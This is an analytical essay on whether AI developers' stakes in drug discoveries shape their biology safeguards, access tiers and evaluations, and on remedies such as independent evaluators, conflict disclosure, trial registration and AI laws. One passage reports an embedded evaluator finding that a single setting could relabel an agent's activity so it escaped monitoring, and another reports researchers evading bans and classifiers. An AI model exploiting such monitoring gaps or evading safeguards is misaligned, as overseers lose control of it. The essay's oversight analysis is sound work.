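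The timing of Anthropic's decision to loosen its biology blocks looks suspicious. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a new research app on 30 June. The company bought its two muscle-disease programmes in July and loosened the blocks on 7 August. Six weeks later, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Reuters and Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had its own biology laboratory.

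But Anthropic had announced its intention before the purchase, although not necessarily before the negotiations. When it launched Fable in June, it wrote that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it aimed to reduce false positives afterward.

The topics Anthropic unblocked are better evidence of why it made the change than the date is. Its drug programmes would gain nothing from better answers about symptoms, but they might gain from molecular design, which Anthropic kept blocked for the public. Usage revenue is a better explanation, because ordinary subscribers and clinicians had been getting answers from a weaker model than the one they had chosen.

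A share in drug discoveries should not affect how Anthropic restricts cybersecurity, so its cybersecurity restrictions are a useful comparison for those in biology. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cut cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% and began to let the public use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, which is a dual-use task. It continued to block dual-use research in biology. If the drug programmes had been behind the loosening, Anthropic would more likely have loosened the biology restrictions and kept the cybersecurity ones.

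The remaining blocks raise a different suspicion, that Anthropic was keeping a valuable tool from its competitors. Anthropic can use Mythos, the less restricted form of Fable, for its own research. In August its *Claude accelerates protein design* described the company's experiments in that field. In September the company reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets were viable binders, compared with a typical 10–15%. Both of Anthropic's drug programmes use antibodies, which also work by binding to targets, so its scientists could benefit from a skill that most rival drug companies could get only from a weaker model.

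Several facts count against this explanation. Anthropic blocked molecular design in June, before the purchase, and the block costs it sales to drug companies. HLTH (2026) reports that selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5 at its June launch. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and that Anthropic restored it for some US organizations after the government approved. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that the controls had also affected the public model. An outsider who saw only that a foreign drug company had lost access could easily have blamed Anthropic for a government restriction.

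Anthropic has since opened a formal route for drug researchers, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The first participants had enrolled by September, when only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic made similar exemptions before it had drug programmes. In 2025, it was already letting some users bypass its classifiers after checking their organization's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies.

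### Who gets GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has no known share in discoveries made with its models, so its rules for GPT-Rosalind show what a developer might do without one. It too restricts the public and exempts drug companies. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the first customers, along with the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the company limits access to maximize use while reducing the potential for misuse. So an exemption for drug companies does not by itself show that the developer has a share in their drugs.

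According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organization must meet three conditions:

- It must do legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit.
- It must have adequate governance and controls against misuse.
- It must limit the model to approved users in a secure environment.

The first condition leaves the most room for judgment. Applicants can claim a public benefit for almost any drug programme, so a developer with a royalty could honestly find its partner's application unusually persuasive. An outside auditor could check the other two conditions more easily.

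OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for customers, explains how an organization gets access to the model. An authorized member applies, verifies the organization and describes the intended research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and prices before anyone can start. Approval covers internal work only, so a customer cannot build the model into a product for outsiders. A university laboratory's approval does not extend to the rest of the university.

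Access widened in several steps during 2026.

| Date | Who could apply or gained access |
|---|---|
| April | Qualified business customers in the United States |
| May | Vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence |
| September | Eligible organizations worldwide |
| October | Eligible US university laboratories, with sponsored access |
| By November | A limited set of approved organizations, for the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research |

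Some of this expansion brought OpenAI little or no immediate income. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for work such as disease surveillance and pandemic preparedness, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* confirms that the company covers the costs. Free access can still benefit OpenAI commercially if it wins future customers or the goodwill of governments. Paying customers bring in ordinary usage revenue, and BioTender found published prices of $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million tokens it produced.

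OpenAI has widened access, but it now has two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for more advanced biology. Discovery users get an older model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring, and they need a further review to move up to Research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme for organizations that want to use the company's general-purpose models.

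Access tiers let a developer admit more customers without giving all of them its most dangerous capabilities. They also give a developer with a stake in its partners' discoveries a less visible way to favour those partners. It could approve a partner and the partner's rival for trusted access on the same day but put only the partner in the higher tier.

OpenAI's help page does not give the number of applicants the company rejects or name the organizations that have the newest model. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* told applicants that the company might be unable to admit them but that they could be eligible later. A rejected drug company would have trouble telling whether it was turned down because it failed the safety review, applied before there was room, or competed with a favoured partner. OpenAI has no known partner of that kind, so this is a prediction about how a stake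 in discoveries might affect such a scheme.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for worrying research in places where it doesn't offer Claude. The subjects included bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it investigated and withheld the researchers' names, institutions, countries and techniques.

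McPhillips's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, is more alarming than Anthropic's own account. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it described the cases as evidence of dual-use research linked to states of concern rather than of an imminent threat. A separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to those states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

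Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts. Its safeguards had worked well in only two of the five cases, and one group had regained access within days of a ban. In the toxin cases, the classifier had let most of the work proceed. Anthropic says this happened because a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent in such technical work.

By then Anthropic had owned its two drug programmes for about two months, so owning them did not stop it from publishing evidence that people could misuse its models in biology. But the disclosure put little of its income at risk. The scientists were in places where Anthropic had no legitimate sales to lose, and none of the five cases threatened the muscle-disease programmes. Anthropic also concluded that trusted access, which it was about to open to more customers, was the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. That conclusion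 may be correct, but it also suited the company commercially.

The bans are weaker evidence than the publication, because Anthropic dates at least three of them to May, before it bought the programmes. One banned researcher was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants, but the date makes it unlikely that Anthropic was shutting out a future competitor. The stated reason for the ban was that the researcher had evaded the regional restrictions.

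The rest of the document also suggests that Anthropic publishes misuse cases as a general policy. Biology was one of seven subjects, which also included cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic had issued three such reports in 2025, before it had any known drug programmes. A developer that already publishes its misuse cases may continue to do so after acquiring a stake. Misuse by a paying drug partner would be a harder test, because publishing the case would put discovery income at risk.

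### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic's drug business

AlphaFold 3 is clearer evidence that a developer can restrict a model to protect its stake in discoveries. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced the model in *Nature* in May 2024, four months after Isomorphic signed its contracts with Lilly and Novartis. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it could predict how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs. Isomorphic Labs said it was already working with pharmaceutical companies to apply the model to drug design.

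The two companies had released AlphaFold 3 without its code. Scientists could use it free on a website, but only for non-commercial work and with limits on which molecules they could enter. According to a protest letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the site allowed ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules. Even without the limit on molecules, a chemist with 10,000 candidates would have needed 1,000 days to run them all. These restrictions therefore removed much of the model's value for designing drugs.

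The letter's authors objected on scientific grounds, arguing that nobody could verify the paper's claims without the code or a program they could run. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The journal had accepted pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, which the letter's authors said would take months to turn into working software. The biotechnology magazine GEN reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter.

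*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors, including biosecurity, when it decides whether authors must share code. But an article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. The company initially said that the website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report that Human Progress reproduces in part.

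DeepMind soon gave in to the protest and promised to release the model within six months. Later in 2024 it let anyone download the code for non-commercial use. It gave the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without, only to academics who asked for them.

These terms help separate the two motives. DeepMind's rule depended on whether users were academics and whether they wanted to make money, whereas a biosecurity rule would depend on how trustworthy they were or how dangerous their research was. An academic studying a dangerous virus could request the weights, but a reputable company designing a painkiller could not. Biosecurity may also have influenced the decision, since a university affiliation is some check on a user, but it does not explain the ban on commercial use.

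Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that competitors had nonetheless come close to matching AlphaFold 3 with similar models by February 2026. One was Boltz-2, an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could also predict how strongly a drug would bind to its target.

Isomorphic has become more secretive since. In February 2026 it published a 27-page report on the performance of its new drug-design system but kept the system and the details of how it works private. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open-source versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called the system a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details." By then Isomorphic also had a drug-development deal with Johnson & Johnson.

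AlphaFold 3 is direct evidence about restriction, because the developer cited commercial interests while its sister company held royalty contracts that depended on such models. It is much weaker evidence about the disclosure of dangers, because a company can hide its methods from competitors and still be candid about misuse. The scientists wanted the code to reproduce and extend the work, and the dispute did not concern an alarming test result.

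### The four cases compared

| Case | Known stake at the time | What the developer did | How well a stake explains it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | Two drug programmes, bought in July | Unblocked everyday biology and kept research blocked | Poorly: the change did not help drug design, and the remaining blocks predate the purchase | False positives, usage revenue, fear of misuse |
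| GPT-Rosalind, 2026 | None known | Admitted vetted organizations and widened access in steps | Not at all, so it serves as a baseline | Sales, fear of misuse, public benefit |
| Anthropic's misuse report, September 2026 | Two drug programmes at publication, but none known at the time of at least three bans | Banned accounts and published five cases | Poorly: a stake might have favoured silence, though little income was at risk | Regional rules, security, promotion of trusted access |
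| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Isomorphic's milestone and royalty contracts | Withheld the code, then released it for non-commercial use | Well: DeepMind cited commercial interests | Biosecurity, which *Nature*'s editor mentioned |

AlphaFold 3 was more closely tied to its developer's stake than the models in the other cases. Isomorphic's contracts paid for the kind of drug design that AlphaFold 3 made easier, so a competitor with the same model could have reduced the value of those contracts. Anthropic's two programmes are a tiny part of a business that mostly sells access to its models, and it loses a customer whenever it excludes a drug company. The incentive to exclude rivals should therefore be stronger for a specialized drug-design company than for a developer of general-purpose models. This is still a prediction, because there is only one clear case of each kind.

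### Records that would reveal the motive

A developer's internal records could answer some questions that its public statements don't. For Fable 5, the most useful records would be dated drafts of the classifier's rules, with the names of the people who commented on them. If a draft from June already contained the August boundary, the purchase of Mithril probably did not affect it. Commercial motives would look much more likely if an early draft had let the public use Fable 5 for molecular design and the drug team had objected.

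An investigator could also compare each restriction with two rankings of topics, one by danger and one by commercial value, both made before the decision. Suppose biosecurity experts ranked virology first for danger and antibody design tenth, while the drug team ranked antibody design first for commercial value. If the developer blocked antibody design but left more dangerous topics open, it would need to explain why. The comparison doesn't help with topics that rank high on both lists, which may include toxicity prediction.

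For trusted access, the key record is a log of every application, including the rejected ones. A fair test for favouritism compares approval rates among applicants with similar security. Suppose that a developer approves 9 of 10 drug partners (90%) and 45 of 90 other applicants (50%). If all the partners have strong security, as do 40 of the other applicants, and the developer approved 36 of those 40, then the approval rate among applicants with strong security is 90% for both groups, and the difference in security explains the overall gap. The log would also need to include the tier each applicant received and how long it waited, because a developer could favour a partner by approving it six months before its rivals.

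The same log should cover the developer's own scientists. If they use an unrestricted model for their drug programmes without meeting the conditions set for outside companies, they are exempt because of who employs them rather than on safety grounds. This can be justified, since a developer can supervise its own staff more closely than a customer's, but the records should show that supervision.

For AlphaFold 3, an investigator would look for a biosecurity assessment that DeepMind completed before it chose the website's limits, and for messages between DeepMind and Isomorphic about competitors. An assessment that recommended those particular limits would be evidence of a safety motive, though much weaker evidence if it was written after the protest began.

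Written reasons can mislead, because staff who expect others to read their messages may record only the scientific arguments, and motivated reasoning may lead them to believe those arguments. Records of what a developer did in similar cases are harder to explain away. If a developer banned an outside scientist for redesigning toxins but only warned a drug partner doing the same work, it would need a scientific justification for the difference, however carefully it had worded both decisions.

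## Can outside evaluators, declared interests or legal duties offset a stake?

Outsiders seldom see the internal records that might show whether a royalty influenced a developer's safety decision. Some remedies do not require proof of motive. Outsiders can run or check the tests, the developer can declare its interest and commit to a test plan in advance, and the law can impose duties. No researcher has measured how any of these remedies affects a developer with a stake in discoveries, so the evidence is by analogy, mostly from pollution audits, laboratory experiments on advice, and clinical trials.

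### Auditors that the factory did not choose

In Gujarat, India, many factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a client. With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the usual system.

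For the other group, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the factories, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

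The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Evidence from finance suggests that payment matters on its own. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) covers a period in the early 1970s when the rating agency Moody's charged the companies it rated, while its rival S&P still charged investors. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds until 1974, when S&P began charging companies too and its ratings rose to match.

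Random assignment also has limits. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the Gujarat economists doubled inspections at some factories and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. For AI, this suggests assigning evaluators independently but letting them choose what to examine.

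### Who chooses, pays and edits AI evaluators

Outside evaluators usually test an AI model remotely, shortly before its release. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the developer, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what the developer's own risk assessors have.

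In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI, embedded an employee at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it was no longer monitored at all. A remote tester would have had little chance of finding that. An embedded evaluator with access to a biology team might similarly learn that managers had shelved a laboratory trial.

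METR's terms have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so the veto right did not prevent the publication of criticism in this case. The case cannot show how Anthropic would treat an alarming biological result, because the review concerned AI systems acting against their developers' wishes and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's own report.

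Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees would work in the company's offices and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

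In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers how far they depended on the redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

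The table compares the METR arrangement with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Usual Gujarat audit | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A random draw | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | METR's donors, though AI companies supply free use of their models |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Not routinely | Yes, at randomly chosen factories | No regular outside recheck is known |
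| Who receives the results? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic and the public, after any redactions |

METR's funding is closer to the arrangement in the experiment than to that of the usual audit. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But it still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and a developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may invite reviews mainly when they expect favourable findings.

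Personal ties can also compromise an evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify such people from auditing their friends. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed. They also want evaluators to declare conflicts and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. But few people have the necessary skills, so excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would be impractical.

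Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help other companies adopt Claude. An evaluator could also have a stake in discoveries without owning Anthropic shares, for example by holding shares in a drug company whose research depends on Claude. A rule about equity in the developer would not cover that interest, but a broader duty to declare financial ties could.

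AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than factory chimneys. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra is discussing loss of control, where the science is least settled. A second team could repeat a written virology test in days, but repeating an eight-week laboratory trial would cost about as much as the original.

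### What an assigned evaluator would change

In the earlier worked example, the developer with a $200 million stake expected to lose $8 million by running the trial, including the trial's $2 million cost. If a central fund covered that cost, the developer would still expect to lose $6 million and would still skip the trial. An evaluator who could order the trial without the developer's consent would take the decision away from the person with the stake.

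An outside evaluator's effect on reporting depends on its right to publish. A developer could redact a drug partner's name for good commercial reasons, but the same redaction might hide why the developer postponed a test. METR's right to tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions partly addresses this problem. The evaluator could also give the full facts to a government agency.

No AI evaluator can order a developer to restrict a model. Auditors in Gujarat could not order a factory to clean up either, but their reports went to a regulator that could punish it. This is probably why the worst polluters responded most. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take unresolved concerns first to a senior employee, then to the board and, in serious cases, to the government. These proposals mainly concern how developers use AI internally. As of early November, METR had not published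 a review of Anthropic's biological or chemical safeguards, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

### What people do after declaring a conflict

A system card could state that the developer earns royalties on antiviral drugs designed with the model. Readers could then treat the card's virology results with more caution. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that shows how such disclosure can go wrong.

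Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to each participant. The experimenters paid some advisers when the participant's estimate was accurate and others when it was high. They told only some participants about the second kind of payment.

| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
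|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| From high estimates, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed raised their suggestions by about $4. Participants distrusted them and discounted their advice more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to exaggerate because the participants had been warned.

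Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) reported less biased advice when disclosure came with a chance to penalize the adviser. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where the adviser's role carries a strong duty to put clients first. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Many who would have had to disclose a conflict chose not to have one, and their advice improved.

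That last result may be the most relevant to AI developers, because they can choose whether to accept a royalty. OpenAI could charge a fixed fee instead and declare that it has no share in its customers' drugs. Alphabet would find this harder, because Isomorphic has already signed its contracts. The coin experiments are otherwise a loose analogy, because their advisers were mostly strangers who faced no regulator, while a developer publishes system cards repeatedly under its own name.

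Readers also vary in how they respond to declared interests. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named a company rather than a public agency as the funder, even if the trial was rigorous. But in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John and colleagues (2019) found little difference in reviewers' scores. They had randomly chosen which reviewers saw the authors' declarations for 1,480 papers submitted to a medical journal. This suggests that readers shouldn't be relied on to make the right correction.

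Bansal and Maini propose that companies that evaluate AI models publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate their evaluation staff from their commercial staff. A developer's version could give the type of stake, its medical field and a range for its value, and state whether anyone who judged the safety results would profit from it. A developer with no stake would write "none", so that no developer could hide a stake by leaving the entry blank.

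Declaring a stake would not make a developer run another test, and it could make the developer's reporting either franker or more biased. Its clearest use is in helping outsiders check restrictions on access. For example, an outsider who knew that a developer had a share in one company's antiviral drugs could ask why that company had better access to virology tools than its rivals did.

### Registering an evaluation before it starts

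Medical researchers also make a more demanding declaration when they enter a clinical trial's plan, including its main outcome, in a public registry before the trial begins. If a company later reports only its most flattering outcome, readers can still find the one it dropped in the registry.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) after 2000, when registration had become standard for these trials. Other changes in medicine could explain some of the decline. Company co-sponsorship was unrelated to the results, so the study suggests that registration curbs selective reporting in general, including by researchers who have no share in a drug.

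Sponsors of registered clinical trials often fail to report results as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that US law required to post results within a year. About 41% did so on time and 64% eventually. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at that point the government had never imposed one.

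A registered plan also helps only if someone compares it with the final paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. Researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without telling readers.

To register a virology uplift trial, an AI developer would file its plan before the first volunteer started work. The plan would state the model version, whether its filters were on, the number of volunteers, their tasks, the time allowed, and the score that would count as dangerous. For a written test, it would also explain how refusals affect the score. The way refusals were counted took GPT-6 Astra over one of OpenAI's thresholds. The developer would also set a date for reporting the result to the public or a government agency.

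To keep details that might help an attacker secret, the developer could deposit the full plan with an agency and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so the agency could later confirm that nobody had altered the plan.

Registration would expose the developer in the earlier example, which ran four trials of 20 people and published only the one in which nobody succeeded. It would also have shown which thresholds OpenAI had set for its protein and DNA tests, since its June and September cards gave different figures. It would work less well for cheap tests, because developers run them on many unfinished versions of a model and registering each run would be impractical. Developers could also run an unregistered pilot, then register a trial only if they liked the results. Medical journals discourage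 this by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Similarly, a government could disregard an unregistered result offered as proof that a model is safe.

A developer that declared in advance what score it would treat as dangerous would have less freedom to explain away an alarming result. But declaring the score would not by itself oblige the developer to restrict the model, and might lead a nervous developer to plan fewer trials.

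### What the laws require in December 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all address catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but they set different requirements for the three decisions.

| | Status in December 2026 | Duty to evaluate | Duty to report | Duty to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Follow the developer's own published framework | Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Apply the safeguards in that framework |
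| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | Similar, with faster incident reports | Largely the same as California's |
| EU, code of practice | Operating; voluntary, but backed by binding law | Test for listed risks, usually with outside evaluators | Send a full report to the EU's AI Office | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |

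SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such risks include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

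The California law does not specify which tests developers must run. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum role for them. The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided it describes and justifies the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years.

Other parts of SB 53 could still counter the effect of a stake. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could not lawfully claim that a trial had found no such risk when it had. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Large developers must also send California's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could include a powerful model that a company keeps for its own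 drug research. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Lawmakers dropped an earlier ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the provision that would have most directly constrained developers' decisions about restricting a model. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

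The European code has the strongest testing requirements. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations to assess risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations." A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched properly and found nobody suitable. The company sends its full safety report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk.

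Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, so some specialised drug-design tools may not be covered.

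None of the three requires a developer to declare a royalty, milestone payment or drug programme. The closest provision is in the European code, which calls for a healthy risk culture and suggests, as one example of how to create it, giving risk-assessment staff enough independence and the right incentives to judge risks without bias. A bonus tied to a drug's success would fit poorly with that aim, but the code does not mention such bonuses, and a company could comply while owning the drug.

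Illinois's SB 315, cited by Charnock and colleagues, would require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, but the developer would still write that framework.

### What investors have a right to know

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose a discovery stake only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court decided that companies should weigh an uncertain event's probability against its size. By that test, the $4.75 million royalty calculated earlier is negligible to a company as large as Anthropic. Isomorphic's two upfront fees, totalling $82.5 million, equalled about 0.02% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. A company may therefore not have to disclose a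 stake even if it is large enough to influence the staff working on the drug.

Dangerous findings are more likely to be material, because a ban could cost a developer billions. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy that had not disclosed reports of users losing their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could still be material. By analogy, a developer could not safely ignore an alarming result just because it came from a small trial.

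Silence is harder to punish than a misleading statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission does not violate the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes another statement misleading. A developer that told investors it tested thoroughly for biological risks, knowing it had cancelled its only laboratory trial, might be liable for a half-truth. A developer that made no claim about its testing would be safer. The rules for prospectuses are stricter about omissions, but they too concern what investors need to know.

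Warnings to investors can also be very general. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a passage on biological misuse from the company's prospectus, and it contains no test score. OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to file the regular public reports that listed companies do.

### Developers' influence on the rules

Developers also try to shape the laws that would constrain them. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for the life sciences. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* describes them as a policy pitch for wider access to medical and scientific data and for investment in computing power, laboratories and energy. These measures would make AI more useful for finding drugs and so raise the value of any future royalty. They would also increase OpenAI's usage revenue, so a developer may seek them even without a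 stake. The article does not mention any request for weaker safety tests.

Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill that later leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival proposal, and doubted that it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nothing known about the draft ties it to Anthropic's two drug programmes, which the company already owned by the time of this dispute. The bill dealt with advanced AI in general, and the company had publicly supported SB 53 in 2025, before it owned any drugs. There would be better evidence of a stake's influence if a developer acquired a royalty and soon afterwards asked lawmakers to exempt drug research from testing, while its rivals without royalties did not.

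### A test that nobody ran

A declaration of interest has no effect when a manager rejects a trial before it is run, because there is no result for readers to doubt. A registry would not record the omission either, unless developers had to file an entry for each test on a standard list and explain any they skipped. California's law would cover the omission only if the developer's own framework had promised the trial, and securities law only if the developer had misled investors about its testing.

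An embedded evaluator could discover the rejected proposal by reading internal documents or interviewing the scientist who made it. The evaluator's agreement would have to cover biology, and there is no public sign that METR's work at Anthropic did. Without the authority to order the trial, the evaluator could only report that the developer had refused to run it.

A legal duty to test applies directly to the decision whether to run a trial, while a duty only to report rewards developers for not knowing what a trial would show. The European code comes closest to imposing a duty to test. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The developer in the worked example saved $8 million by skipping its trial, so even a 0.6% chance of that fine would make skipping it unprofitable. But the code does not prescribe an eight-week laboratory trial, and a developer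 could argue that written tests and expert red-teaming were enough. To close that gap, a regulator would have to specify the trial or appoint an evaluator to choose one, much as Gujarat's regulator appointed auditors instead of letting factories pick their own.
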